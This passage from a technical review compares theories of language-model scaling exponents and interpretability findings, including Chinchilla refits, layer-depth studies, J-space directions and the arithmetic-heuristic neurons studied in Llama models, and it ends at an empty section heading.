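The random graph is a problem for the discrete-skill account because the obvious quanta, the individual transitions, are all equally common on an unbiased walk. Hutter's memorising learner would then improve exponentially, not as a power law. A defender could reply that the network's real quanta are something else, with unequal frequencies that arise during training. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws may develop in the network's activations, but they did not look for them.

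The context theory is easier to reconcile with these results. Tokens before the current one never help predict the next step of a random walk, so the loss must fall because of better use of the current token, not growth in usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues include a term for this kind of learning in their theory, and assume that it is faster than the growth of context. Exponents of 0.55 and 0.75 for the data that require only the current token are consistent with that assumption, since the theory predicts an exponent below 0.2 for text.

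These experiments therefore show that a power law in the loss doesn't imply a power law in the data. The statistics of language may still affect its exponents, since the parameter exponent for web text was half that for word-pair text with the same architecture and training method. There is also some reason for caution about the graph results, because they depended on the careful search over learning rates. In nearly all the experiments, the fitted exponents changed with the range of sizes used in the fit.

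### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore argue that all current language models have the same exponents, and that the data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. They call a group of systems that share exponents a universality class, a term from physics. If they are right, better data would lower the curve without making it steeper.

Their best evidence concerns training time. When they let the exponent vary, fits to four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. For width and depth, they fixed the exponents at 1 and fitted the three remaining constants to only six Pythia models, which barely tests those exponents, and they call these results less conclusive. The formula also agreed well with the reconstructed losses of the Chinchilla models, after they left out runs with too little training data. Results from a third family,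 Farseer, were consistent with exponents of one third for both parameters and data, but its width and depth grow in exact proportion, so their effects can't be separated.

The opposing evidence is that measured exponents differ between datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a larger exponent for TinyStories than for WikiText and found one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents can also depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network learns its own features.

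Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, object that Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by almost a factor of two.

Liu and Gore also suggest that both sides may be right about different stages of training. In their account, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens early in training, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions become peaked and the loss follows the one-third law. If so, the curve should get steeper as training continues. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent went down when Cagnetta and colleagues included larger training sets, but leaving the loss floor out of the fit would also flatten the curve, so the result doesn't settle the question.

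Barkeshli and colleagues did include a floor, but their exponents still vary. Some of that variation fits Liu and Gore's explanation. The random walks have no single most likely next step, so they don't meet the conditions for the one-third law. As the data become more predictable, from word-pair text to web text, the data exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.41, towards one third.

The width results are harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's exponent of 1. In the runs with the standard setup, the networks always had two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, so depth can't explain the improvement. Most of the parameters in the narrower networks are in the token table, and the total parameter count grows only as about $m^{1.2}$, where $m$ is the width. The parameter exponent of 0.35 therefore corresponds to a width exponent of about 0.4, far below 1. Liu and Gore claim the exponent of 1 only for networks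 that are large and well trained, and these may be too small. But testing the claim then requires an independent way to tell when a network is large enough.

### The exponents for data and parameters

For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the discrete-skills explanation predicts a data exponent of about 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues published a value of 0.28, which seemed encouraging.

That value came from a faulty fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The refitted exponents were 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors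 confirmed this. The early stop also explains the original paper's implausibly narrow error margins, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

With a parameter exponent of 0.348, the discrete-skill theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, about five standard errors below the refitted value. Its exponents also imply that, with the best combination of model size and data, model size should grow as the 0.43 power of computing power, whereas the refit gives 0.51 ± 0.02. The manifold theory, simple kernel theories and Liu and Gore's formula all predict equal exponents for parameters and data, which would give 0.5.

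The Domino effect, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, could correct the prediction. It raises the exponent for training time to $\alpha$. If the model sees each token once, the data exponent also rises to $\alpha$, giving a predicted value of 0.35, which agrees with the refit.

This repair can work only over a limited range. With ten times as much data, the network would have to learn ten times as many skills. The rarest would be about 22 times less common than the rarest before, so the larger dataset would contain fewer than half as many examples of it. Eventually the network would have to learn skills that don't appear in its data. It could do that only by inferring them from other skills, which the original theory doesn't allow.

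A single pair of exponents probably does not describe the Chinchilla models either. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the effect of data separately for each model size and found exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. The separate fits had about a sixth of the joint formula's squared error, but they also have many more adjustable numbers. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses such problems in scaling-law estimation as the "Rashomon effect", the statistical term for different models fitting the same data about equally well.

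The relation between the data and parameter exponents also depends on how researchers train the network. In the standard setup, Barkeshli and colleagues found a larger exponent for data than for parameters on web text, which contradicts the discrete-skills explanation. Most of their other experiments used maximal update parameterization, which keeps the size of the changes to a network's features about the same at every width. With this recipe, the data exponent was the smaller of the two, as the explanation predicts. Four-layer networks trained this way on web text had a data exponent of 0.36, close to the predicted 0.34. The prediction was also fairly close on word-pair text, where the network does have to learn many separate items with very unequal frequencies. The batch size and context length also differed from the standard setup, so the recipe may not be the only cause of the change.

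### Why one matching exponent is weak evidence

Most measured exponents for language lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Matching one of them mostly shows that a theory can be adjusted to fit, because most theories contain a quantity that nobody has measured well. For example, the manifold theory can produce an exponent of one third if the manifold has 12 dimensions, and the discrete-skill theory can produce the same exponent if the distribution of how often skills are used has a suitable tail.

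Michaud and colleagues' comparison with cluster sizes illustrates the problem. They predicted a slope of −1.08 by fitting the Pythia losses without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit suggests roughly doubling the scaling exponent, which would change the prediction to about −1.17. The measured slope of −1.24 is too uncertain to rule out either prediction.

The one-third law predicts a fixed exponent, but measuring that exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. In the original theory, the softmax in the output layer causes the slow improvement. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore have since shown that any softmax in a network, including the one in an attention head, can produce the same exponent if it has to learn peaked distributions. In the Pythia models, the logits of some attention heads grew roughly as the cube root of training time, but those of the output layer did not.

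To check this, they trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to reproduce the logits of an already trained copy, using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output layer's logits soon stopped growing, but some attention logits continued to grow, and the late part of the loss curve still had an exponent close to one third. The output layer therefore can't be the only cause. The two mechanisms give the same loss curve, but measurements inside the network distinguished them.

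Michaud has admitted that no clean experiment could falsify the quanta hypothesis. Its defenders can attribute gradual improvement on a token to many small quanta, and an unexpected learning order to prerequisites or the optimizer.

The universality claim is easier to refute because it specifies its exponents in advance. But Liu and Gore allow for other universality classes, so a different exponent could mean that a model belongs to another class. The context theory is the easiest to refute because researchers can measure its two inputs before training the models it is meant to predict, although they rely partly on trained models to estimate entropy.

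### Experiments that would discriminate

A direct test of the context theory would change the correlations in a corpus while keeping every word's frequency the same. Researchers could cut the text into passages of various lengths and rearrange them so that correlations weaken faster with distance, then measure $\beta$ and $\gamma$ again and train new models. If $\beta$ rose from 0.88 to 1.2 on TinyStories and $\gamma$ stayed at 0.325, the context theory predicts that the data exponent should fall from 0.185 to 0.135. Under Liu and Gore's theory, only the coefficients and the floor should change. The theory of discrete skills makes no firm prediction, because rearranging the text also destroys some skills. But if how often skills are used mostly reflects word frequencies, the exponent should stay about the same.

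Random walks allow the opposite change, since Barkeshli and colleagues can adjust how unequal the transition probabilities are without altering which nodes are connected. They leave a gradual version of this experiment for future work. If each transition is a quantum, making the probabilities fall as $r^{-1.25}$ with rank $r$ instead of $r^{-2}$ should lower the data exponent from 0.5 to 0.2. If the exponent barely changes, the tail of the transition frequencies doesn't set it.

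Researchers could isolate width by varying it while holding the number of parameters fixed, so that doubling the width means using a quarter as many layers. Theories that count only parameters predict almost no change in the loss. Liu and Gore's formula predicts that, starting from the best ratio of width to depth, the part of the loss due to model size would rise by two thirds, because losing layers raises the loss more than the extra width lowers it.

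Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of network shapes is a rough version of this test. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to depth for the Chinchilla models is about 64. By their formula, the 6-layer network with a width of 4,288 should have had a loss roughly 0.3 nats, or about 10%, higher than the 48-layer network with a width of 1,600. The actual difference was under 3%. Six layers may be too few for the formula to apply, and the best ratio is uncertain, so a proper test would use deeper networks and several shapes. Another test would enlarge the feed-forward layers without widening the residual stream. If interference in the stream is the main limit, the extra parameters should help much less than usual.

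Training on repeated data can help show whether the number of steps or the amount of distinct text limits performance. Liu and Gore suggest that the number of steps limits the training of large models, so several passes over a large, varied text could keep lowering the loss. In the context theory, extra passes can't reveal correlations that are too weak to stand out in the sample. Cagnetta and colleagues' models made at least eight passes over each training set and still improved when they had more distinct text, so the amount of text was a limit at that small scale. Nobody has shown where, if anywhere, the number of steps becomes the limit instead.

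The way that shortages of parameters and data combine is informative too. Let $A$ be the loss that limited size would cause on its own and $B$ the loss that limited data would cause. The Chinchilla formula adds them. In the simplest discrete-skill theory, the network lacks a skill if either resource is too small, so the reducible loss is just the larger of $A$ and $B$. A formula from Kaplan and colleagues is close to this:

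$$L = \left(A^{1/b} + B^{1/b}\right)^{b}$$

where $b$ is the data exponent. If $A$ and $B$ are equal and $b$ is 0.095, the result is only 7% larger than $A$, whereas addition would double it. *Skaling* (2026) combines this kind of coupling with the exponents of the Chinchilla formula. On the full set of Farseer runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data. Far beyond the fitted range in both directions, it was barely better. This counts somewhat against simple addition at the sizes tested, but it doesn't confirm discrete skills, since any theory in which the scarcer resource sets the limit would give a similar curve.

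To test whether softmax causes the one-third law, researchers could train a model without softmax attention to match another model's logits with squared error. This removes every softmax that has to learn a peaked distribution, including the one at the output. The loss should then fall much faster than $t^{-1/3}$, and if it doesn't, the slow improvement has some other cause.

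## Which parts of a transformer carry the computation

Theories of scaling treat a network as one object with one loss. Researchers who study the inside of a network often claim that some part of it does most of the computation. They may mean that it performs the most arithmetic operations, holds the most parameters, raises the loss most when removed, or accounts for most of the behaviour that anyone can explain. Even within a single network, which part qualifies depends on the definition.

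### Counting parameters and operations

The attention heads in a standard layer of width $m$ use four kinds of matrix. Two produce the vectors that the heads compare, one produces the information they copy, and one turns the result back into a vector of width $m$. Across all the heads, each kind has $m^2$ entries, so attention has $4m^2$ parameters. The feed-forward part usually has a hidden layer of $4m$ neurons, with one matrix leading in and another leading out. Each has $4m^2$ entries, so the feed-forward part has $8m^2$ parameters. Attention and the feed-forward part together make up the $12m^2$ per layer in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. If the width is 4,096, each layer has about 67 million parameters in attention and 134 million in the feed-forward part.

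Many recent models add a third feed-forward matrix, a gate that scales each neuron's activation. If the hidden layer stayed the same size, this would raise the feed-forward share from two thirds to three quarters.

The network uses each of these parameters in one multiplication per token, so these multiplications are split between attention and the feed-forward part in the same ratio as the parameters. But attention also has to compare the current token with the earlier ones, which takes arithmetic but no parameters. With $n$ earlier tokens, the comparisons take about $nm$ multiplications and the weighted averages take another $nm$. That brings attention to $4m^2 + 2nm$ multiplications, compared with $8m^2$ for the feed-forward part, so attention does more once $n$ exceeds $2m$. At a width of 4,096, that is after about 8,200 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, attention does more than six times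 as much arithmetic as the feed-forward part, although it has half as many parameters.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Each transformer layer divides its work between attention and a feed-forward network. The architecture lets only attention move information between positions. It does not establish that feed-forward networks retrieve stored knowledge and transform what attention has gathered, so that claim needs evidence.

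The usual account goes back to a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Let $k_j$ be the list of weights leading into neuron $j$ and $v_j$ the list leading out of it. Without the gate, the output of a feed-forward layer for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{4m} \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The key $k_j$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value $v_j$ is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. For example, a key might match text about the Eiffel Tower, and its value might raise the logit of "Paris". Researchers can check this by applying the output layer to $v_j$ directly, which shows which tokens it promotes.

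The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describes feed-forward layers in this way, and cites experiments in which editing their weights changed what a model knows. Unlike a lookup table, however, a feed-forward layer adds up many entries at once. A layer of width 4,096 has 16,384 neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, so a single key and value rarely represent a single fact. Researchers now often look for directions that combine many neurons instead.

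### Memorised text and shared computation

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides feed-forward weights according to how widely the model uses them. It measures this by the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

Curvature averaged over a large body of text is high for directions that many inputs depend on. A direction that helps the model recite a single passage may have very high curvature on that passage but almost none elsewhere. A curvature of 1,000 on one token in a million averages 0.001, while a curvature of 1 on every tenth token averages 0.1, if both are zero on the remaining tokens.

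They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. They recorded the inputs to each feed-forward matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens. They then found the main directions of variation in each and paired every input direction with every output direction. Each pair defines one component of the matrix, and multiplying the amounts of variation along the two directions gives the component's approximate curvature. In two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

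Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorised 48-token passages when given the preceding 64 tokens. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of them. Its average loss on ordinary text rose from 2.95 to 3.13 nats. The effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
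| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The last row exaggerates the contrast, because a recitation counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that got each token right 93% of the time would recite only about 3% of the 48-token passages correctly.

The two rows on factual questions support the key-value account. When the model is given a source text, it can use attention to find the answer and copy it. Otherwise it has to retrieve the answer from its weights, and editing feed-forward weights harmed this retrieval more than it harmed copying. A comparable edit to the attention weights would make the case stronger.

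The edit reduced recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78%, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds of fact barely changed. The damage to arithmetic could also be narrow. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The removed components could hold memorised arithmetic, but Merullo and colleagues point out that they could also be precise, sophisticated structure. Average curvature measures how often the model depends on a component, so even a perfect algorithm for addition would have low average curvature if few tokens in the text required adding numbers. The result therefore leaves open whether arithmetic depends on many specialised neurons or on one general procedure.

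Memorised passages and ordinary text both use the whole range of directions in the weights, in somewhat different proportions, so the weights do not separate neatly into two groups. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, memorised passages activated the lower half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

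### What the later layers add

Deeper models generally perform better. This might be because they carry out longer chains of reasoning, with each layer building on the last, or because they spread the same work over more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found more support for the second explanation.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They ran each problem normally, then again with one layer skipped, and compared what every later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although layers in that half mattered about as much for the model's predictions as those in the first.

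They then skipped layers only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effects at later positions. Most layers in the second half of the network now had almost no effect. These layers evidently adjust the prediction at the current position, largely independently of one another, and contribute little that later positions use. How important a late layer seems therefore depends on whether researchers measure the current prediction or later ones.

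Harder problems did not use more of the network. Csordás and colleagues compared maths problems of different difficulty and questions requiring different numbers of steps, with 20 examples of each kind, and found that the average depth of the influential layers stayed the same. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one network corresponded to the middle of the other. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

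Linear maps could miss new computation that takes up only a small part of the internal state, and the skipping experiments used only ten problems. The pattern also isn't inevitable, because when the researchers trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers.

### Why the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth

If layers do similar work, that would also explain why the depth term in Liu and Gore's formula falls as $1/\ell$. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model turns the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned it by much smaller angles that were similar from layer to layer. Across Pythia models of different depths,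 the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

Suppose that each of $\ell$ layers makes $1/\ell$ of the required change to the residual stream, with an independent error proportional to $1/\ell$. The squares of independent errors add up, so the total squared error is proportional to

$$\ell \times \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\ell}$$

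so doubling the number of layers halves the loss due to limited depth. The other possibility they considered is that the layers take successive steps along a smooth path. In a fully trained network of this kind, each step has an error of about $1/\ell^2$, the total squared error is proportional to $\ell \times \ell^{-4} = \ell^{-3}$, and doubling the depth divides the loss by eight.

Liu and colleagues reproduced both exponents with small student networks of 6 to 48 layers and a 128-layer teacher network. When every teacher layer was different, the exponent was close to 1. When the teacher repeated a single layer, which produces a smooth path, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3. For language models, they fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 reconstructed results from the Chinchilla study. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, well below 3.

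This doesn't entirely rule out a smooth path, because undertrained students on a smooth path also had an exponent near 1. They stayed undertrained for longer when the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, as a language model's are. Liu and colleagues set undertrained networks aside because they want to explain converged ones. But in their group's account of the one-third law, language models learn peaked distributions very slowly, so they may not have converged. Successive layers of the Pythia models changed the residual stream in nearly unrelated directions, which is better evidence against a smooth path.

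Averaging also doesn't explain why the layers are similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, from October 2026, identifies this as the gap in the earlier work and, as its title indicates, looks for the cause in attention. The student networks had no attention, so experiments on them couldn't have revealed such a cause.

Layers that make changes of similar size may still do different jobs. Liu and colleagues gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name and then restored one internal state at a time from the normal run. Restoring a state had the most effect in two groups of layers. They interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting the city. If so, extra layers would make each group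 larger and its average more accurate, without adding new steps.

### A small part of the activations with large effects

Measurements of whole layers can miss what particular directions in the residual stream do. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a small set of directions that Claude models depend on for multi-step reasoning. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain makes it accessible to many specialised processes at once.

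To find the directions, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the network's final state at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and combined it with the output layer to get one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. They call the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reproduce its J-space component, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The directions carry coherent content from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

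In one prompt, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared among the active directions, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. This kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To test whether the rest of the activation could do the same job, they built a second representation of each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into its J-space component, which held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%.

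A direction with a small share of the variance can have a large effect if later layers respond to it strongly. Suppose one direction has 5% of the variance, but the next layer responds to it ten times as strongly as to the rest. Variance grows with the square of the response, so the direction contributes $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ units to the output's variance and everything else contributes 0.95, which means the direction accounts for 84% of the total. For the same reason, the variance a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained is a poor guide to how much of the computation it misses.

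Much of the model's work doesn't depend on the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

Counting characters gave a similar result. When the model continued text wrapped to a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right column, though no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and swapping them changed the answer. The model can evidently use the same information with or without the J-space.

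The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to predict. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little. Even the heaviest version of this ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, grammar judgements, or finding answers in a supplied text. But accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, and translation and summarising became much worse. Most of the computation therefore happens outside the J-space, as measured by the effect on ordinary prediction, but two-step reasoning depends on what is inside it.

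What counts as "outside" depends partly on the method, which finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can miss a concept whose name takes several tokens, even if the model uses that concept in the same way. The method also selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so it's unsurprising that they control its verbal reports. Their role in reasoning that never appears in the output is more informative.

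These experiments also complicate the conclusion that layers don't build on one another. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42, and then the answer 49, appeared at successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed the order. Part of the difference may be that Llama 3.1 70B is an older model. But a network can also make many similar adjustments and still carry out a few steps in sequence. Such a short chain, if it involves only a few directions, could be hard to detect in measurements of how much whole layers influence each other.

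### Why removing a part can mislead

Much of this evidence comes from ablation, and the effects of removing individual components can't simply be added together. If either of two components is sufficient for a behaviour, removing one has no effect and removing both destroys it. If the behaviour needs both, removing either one destroys it, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. Similar layers are close to the first case. If 48 layers each supply an equal part of a correction, removing one reduces the correction by only about 2%, so every layer looks dispensable.

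Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention has changed. In the two-step questions, exchanging the part of a concept outside the J-space changed 28% of the answers. When the researchers held the concept's J-space directions at their original values throughout the network, the same exchange changed only 6%. Most of the effect had therefore come from later layers writing the new concept into the J-space. Similarly, an ablated component can seem less important than it is if later layers recover the same information from elsewhere. Removing the information at many layers prevents some of this, but is more likely to damage unrelated computation.

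A model can compensate for ablation through its own output. Ablating the J-space hurt Claude's performance on GSM8K much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, probably because the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

A successful ablation doesn't show where something is stored, either. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit to layers 23, 24 and 25 with a different kind of edit to layer 21 alone. The first reduced the recitation of memorised training passages to 3.4% and of famous quotations to 16.1%, and the second reduced them to 3.0% and 17.5%. The effects were nearly the same, so neither place can be the only one the model needs for reciting. A third method, trained to suppress memorised passages, reduced the recitation of other training passages to 6% but left 60% of the quotations intact. It would have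 looked almost as thorough as the other two if it had been tested only on training passages.

How researchers label a component also depends on which tasks they test. Merullo and colleagues chose their edit because it stopped the model from reciting, but it also damaged arithmetic. Someone testing only arithmetic might have called the same weights an arithmetic circuit.

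## The view that networks run on many narrow heuristics

Researchers who looked inside several language models found that the models do sums, keep track of board games and compare measurements by using large collections of narrow rules, rather than the procedures people use. Each rule is only a partial guide to the answer, but together the rules usually produce the right one.

There are good reasons to expect networks to rely on many narrow heuristics. Any rule that makes the right token more probable lowers the loss a little, so training can add it before the rest of a longer procedure is in place. A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can run in sequence, while thousands of neurons in a single layer can apply different rules at the same time. And because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the network needs no extra machinery to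 combine the rules' outputs.

### What counts as a heuristic

A heuristic covers more cases than a memorised answer but fewer than a general procedure. To add any two whole numbers from 0 to 300, a network that memorised the answers would need an entry for each of the 90,601 possible questions, while one that carried digits could use the same procedure for all of them. The rule "if both numbers are even, the answer is even" is a heuristic. It applies to about a quarter of the questions and rules out half of the possible answers to them, but it rarely determines the answer by itself.

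Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, formally define a heuristic for the task of choosing the larger of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Let $g$ be the rule that always picks the larger quantity. A heuristic is a rule $f$ that relies on simple, interpretable cues and gives the wrong answer for at least one pair $x$, so that $f(x)\neq g(x)$.

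"Choose the one with the larger number" is a heuristic, because it picks 110 cm. A bag of heuristics adds up several cues $c_j$, each with its own weight $w_j$:

$$A(x)=\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)$$

The definition applies to single rules. With suitable cues and weights, the sum can be right for every pair even if each cue alone is sometimes wrong, so finding heuristics in a network doesn't show that the whole network is unreliable.

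### The arithmetic circuit

The most detailed evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, an older open model, without further training on arithmetic. The prompts were short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". In these models, each whole number up to a limit (1,000 for the Llama models) is a single token, so each prompt had four tokens and the answer had one. The results were similar in all four models, and the figures below are for Llama 3 8B unless another model is named.

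To find the circuit, they used activation patching on 100 correctly answered prompts for each of the four operations. They replaced the activations of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability moved towards that prompt's answer.

Few attention heads mattered, and three of them were used in all four operations. Each of the three copied one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. Most of the remaining effect came from feed-forward layers. A linear classifier could recover the answer accurately only at the final position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network appear to produce the answer.

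When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 and reached only 0.90. These scores depend on the ratio of the right answer's logit to the highest logit, so they don't measure the share of problems the circuit gets right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers wrongly.

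In the later feed-forward layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. The sets of neurons for different operations overlapped only partly, so the researchers treated each operation as a separate circuit.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many plots had recognisable patterns, such as stripes or bands. They sorted these patterns into five kinds.

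| Kind of heuristic | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The digits of a number or the result fit a template | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
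| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of suitable answers. For instance, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 promotes the tokens in that interval. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers can't do this and often pass information to later layers instead.

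An automatic procedure then assigned neurons to heuristics. For a heuristic that applied to 500 prompts, for example, it took the 500 prompts on which a neuron was most active and counted a match if the heuristic applied to at least 60% of them. For heuristics that promote answers directly, it also took into account how much the neuron raised the right answer's logit. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic.

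A 60% overlap is a much stricter test for narrow heuristics than for broad ones. If a rule applies to 1% of the prompts, an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 1%. If the rule is "the first number is even", the chance overlap is about 50%. The 91% figure therefore includes matches of very different strength. To choose the threshold, the researchers estimated by hand how many matches were false and how many the procedure missed.

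### How weak votes single out an answer

Suppose four neurons fire on "226 − 68 =". One is the neuron for results between 150 and 180, which does fire on this prompt. The other three are invented examples of the kinds in the table: one promotes answers from 110 to 160, one promotes answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and one promotes even answers. Each adds 2 to the logit of every answer it promotes, and all logits start at zero.

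| Answer | 150–180 | 110–160 | Remainder 3 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 153 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 156 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 168 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 138 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 458 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each of the four neurons promotes at least 31 numbers, but 158 is the only one that all four promote. If the possible answers are the numbers from 0 to 999, the final softmax gives 158 a probability of about 16% and each of the twelve next most likely numbers about 2%. A model that outputs its most probable token would therefore output 158. If the network had two neurons of each kind, the probability of 158 would rise to 79%, which is one reason a network might have many overlapping heuristics.

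The example leaves out how a neuron can respond to a property of the result before the network has worked out the result. The rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to detect a range, but detecting the remainder requires something like the last digit of the answer, so part of the subtraction has already happened. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first layer that respond to properties of single numbers, such as ending in 8, and suggest that later neurons combine these responses. They don't trace how the combination works, and this step could contain a compact algorithm, such as addition by rotation on a helix.

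### What happens when the heuristics are removed

If the heuristics produce the answers, removing one should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues switched off one heuristic at a time by disabling all its neurons. Accuracy on the sums that heuristic applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually fell less on other sums.

If the heuristics vote, we would expect a partial loss. In the example above, removing the remainder neuron leaves 158 tied with 150, 152, 154, 156 and 160, but any other heuristic that favours 158 would break the tie. The researchers also found that some neurons fail to fire on sums where their heuristic applies, so removing them does not affect the answers to those sums.

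In a second test, they predicted which heuristics would apply to a sum using only its numbers and correct answer, then removed neurons from several of those heuristics at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

This shows that the labels are informative, because they predict which neurons a given sum depends on, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the whole mechanism. A neuron that is very active on a sum will normally matter more to that sum than one that is barely active, even if both are parts of a compact algorithm that uses different neurons for different numbers.

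A bag of heuristics should also make mistakes that a correct procedure would not. With numbers up to 300, Llama 3 8B scored 97% in addition and 84% in multiplication. The researchers compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones to test whether the model fails when too few heuristics apply. On average, slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they raised the right answer's logit a little less. This fits the theory, but the gap was small, and a wrong answer almost by definition involves a lower logit for the right one.

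### How the heuristics develop during training

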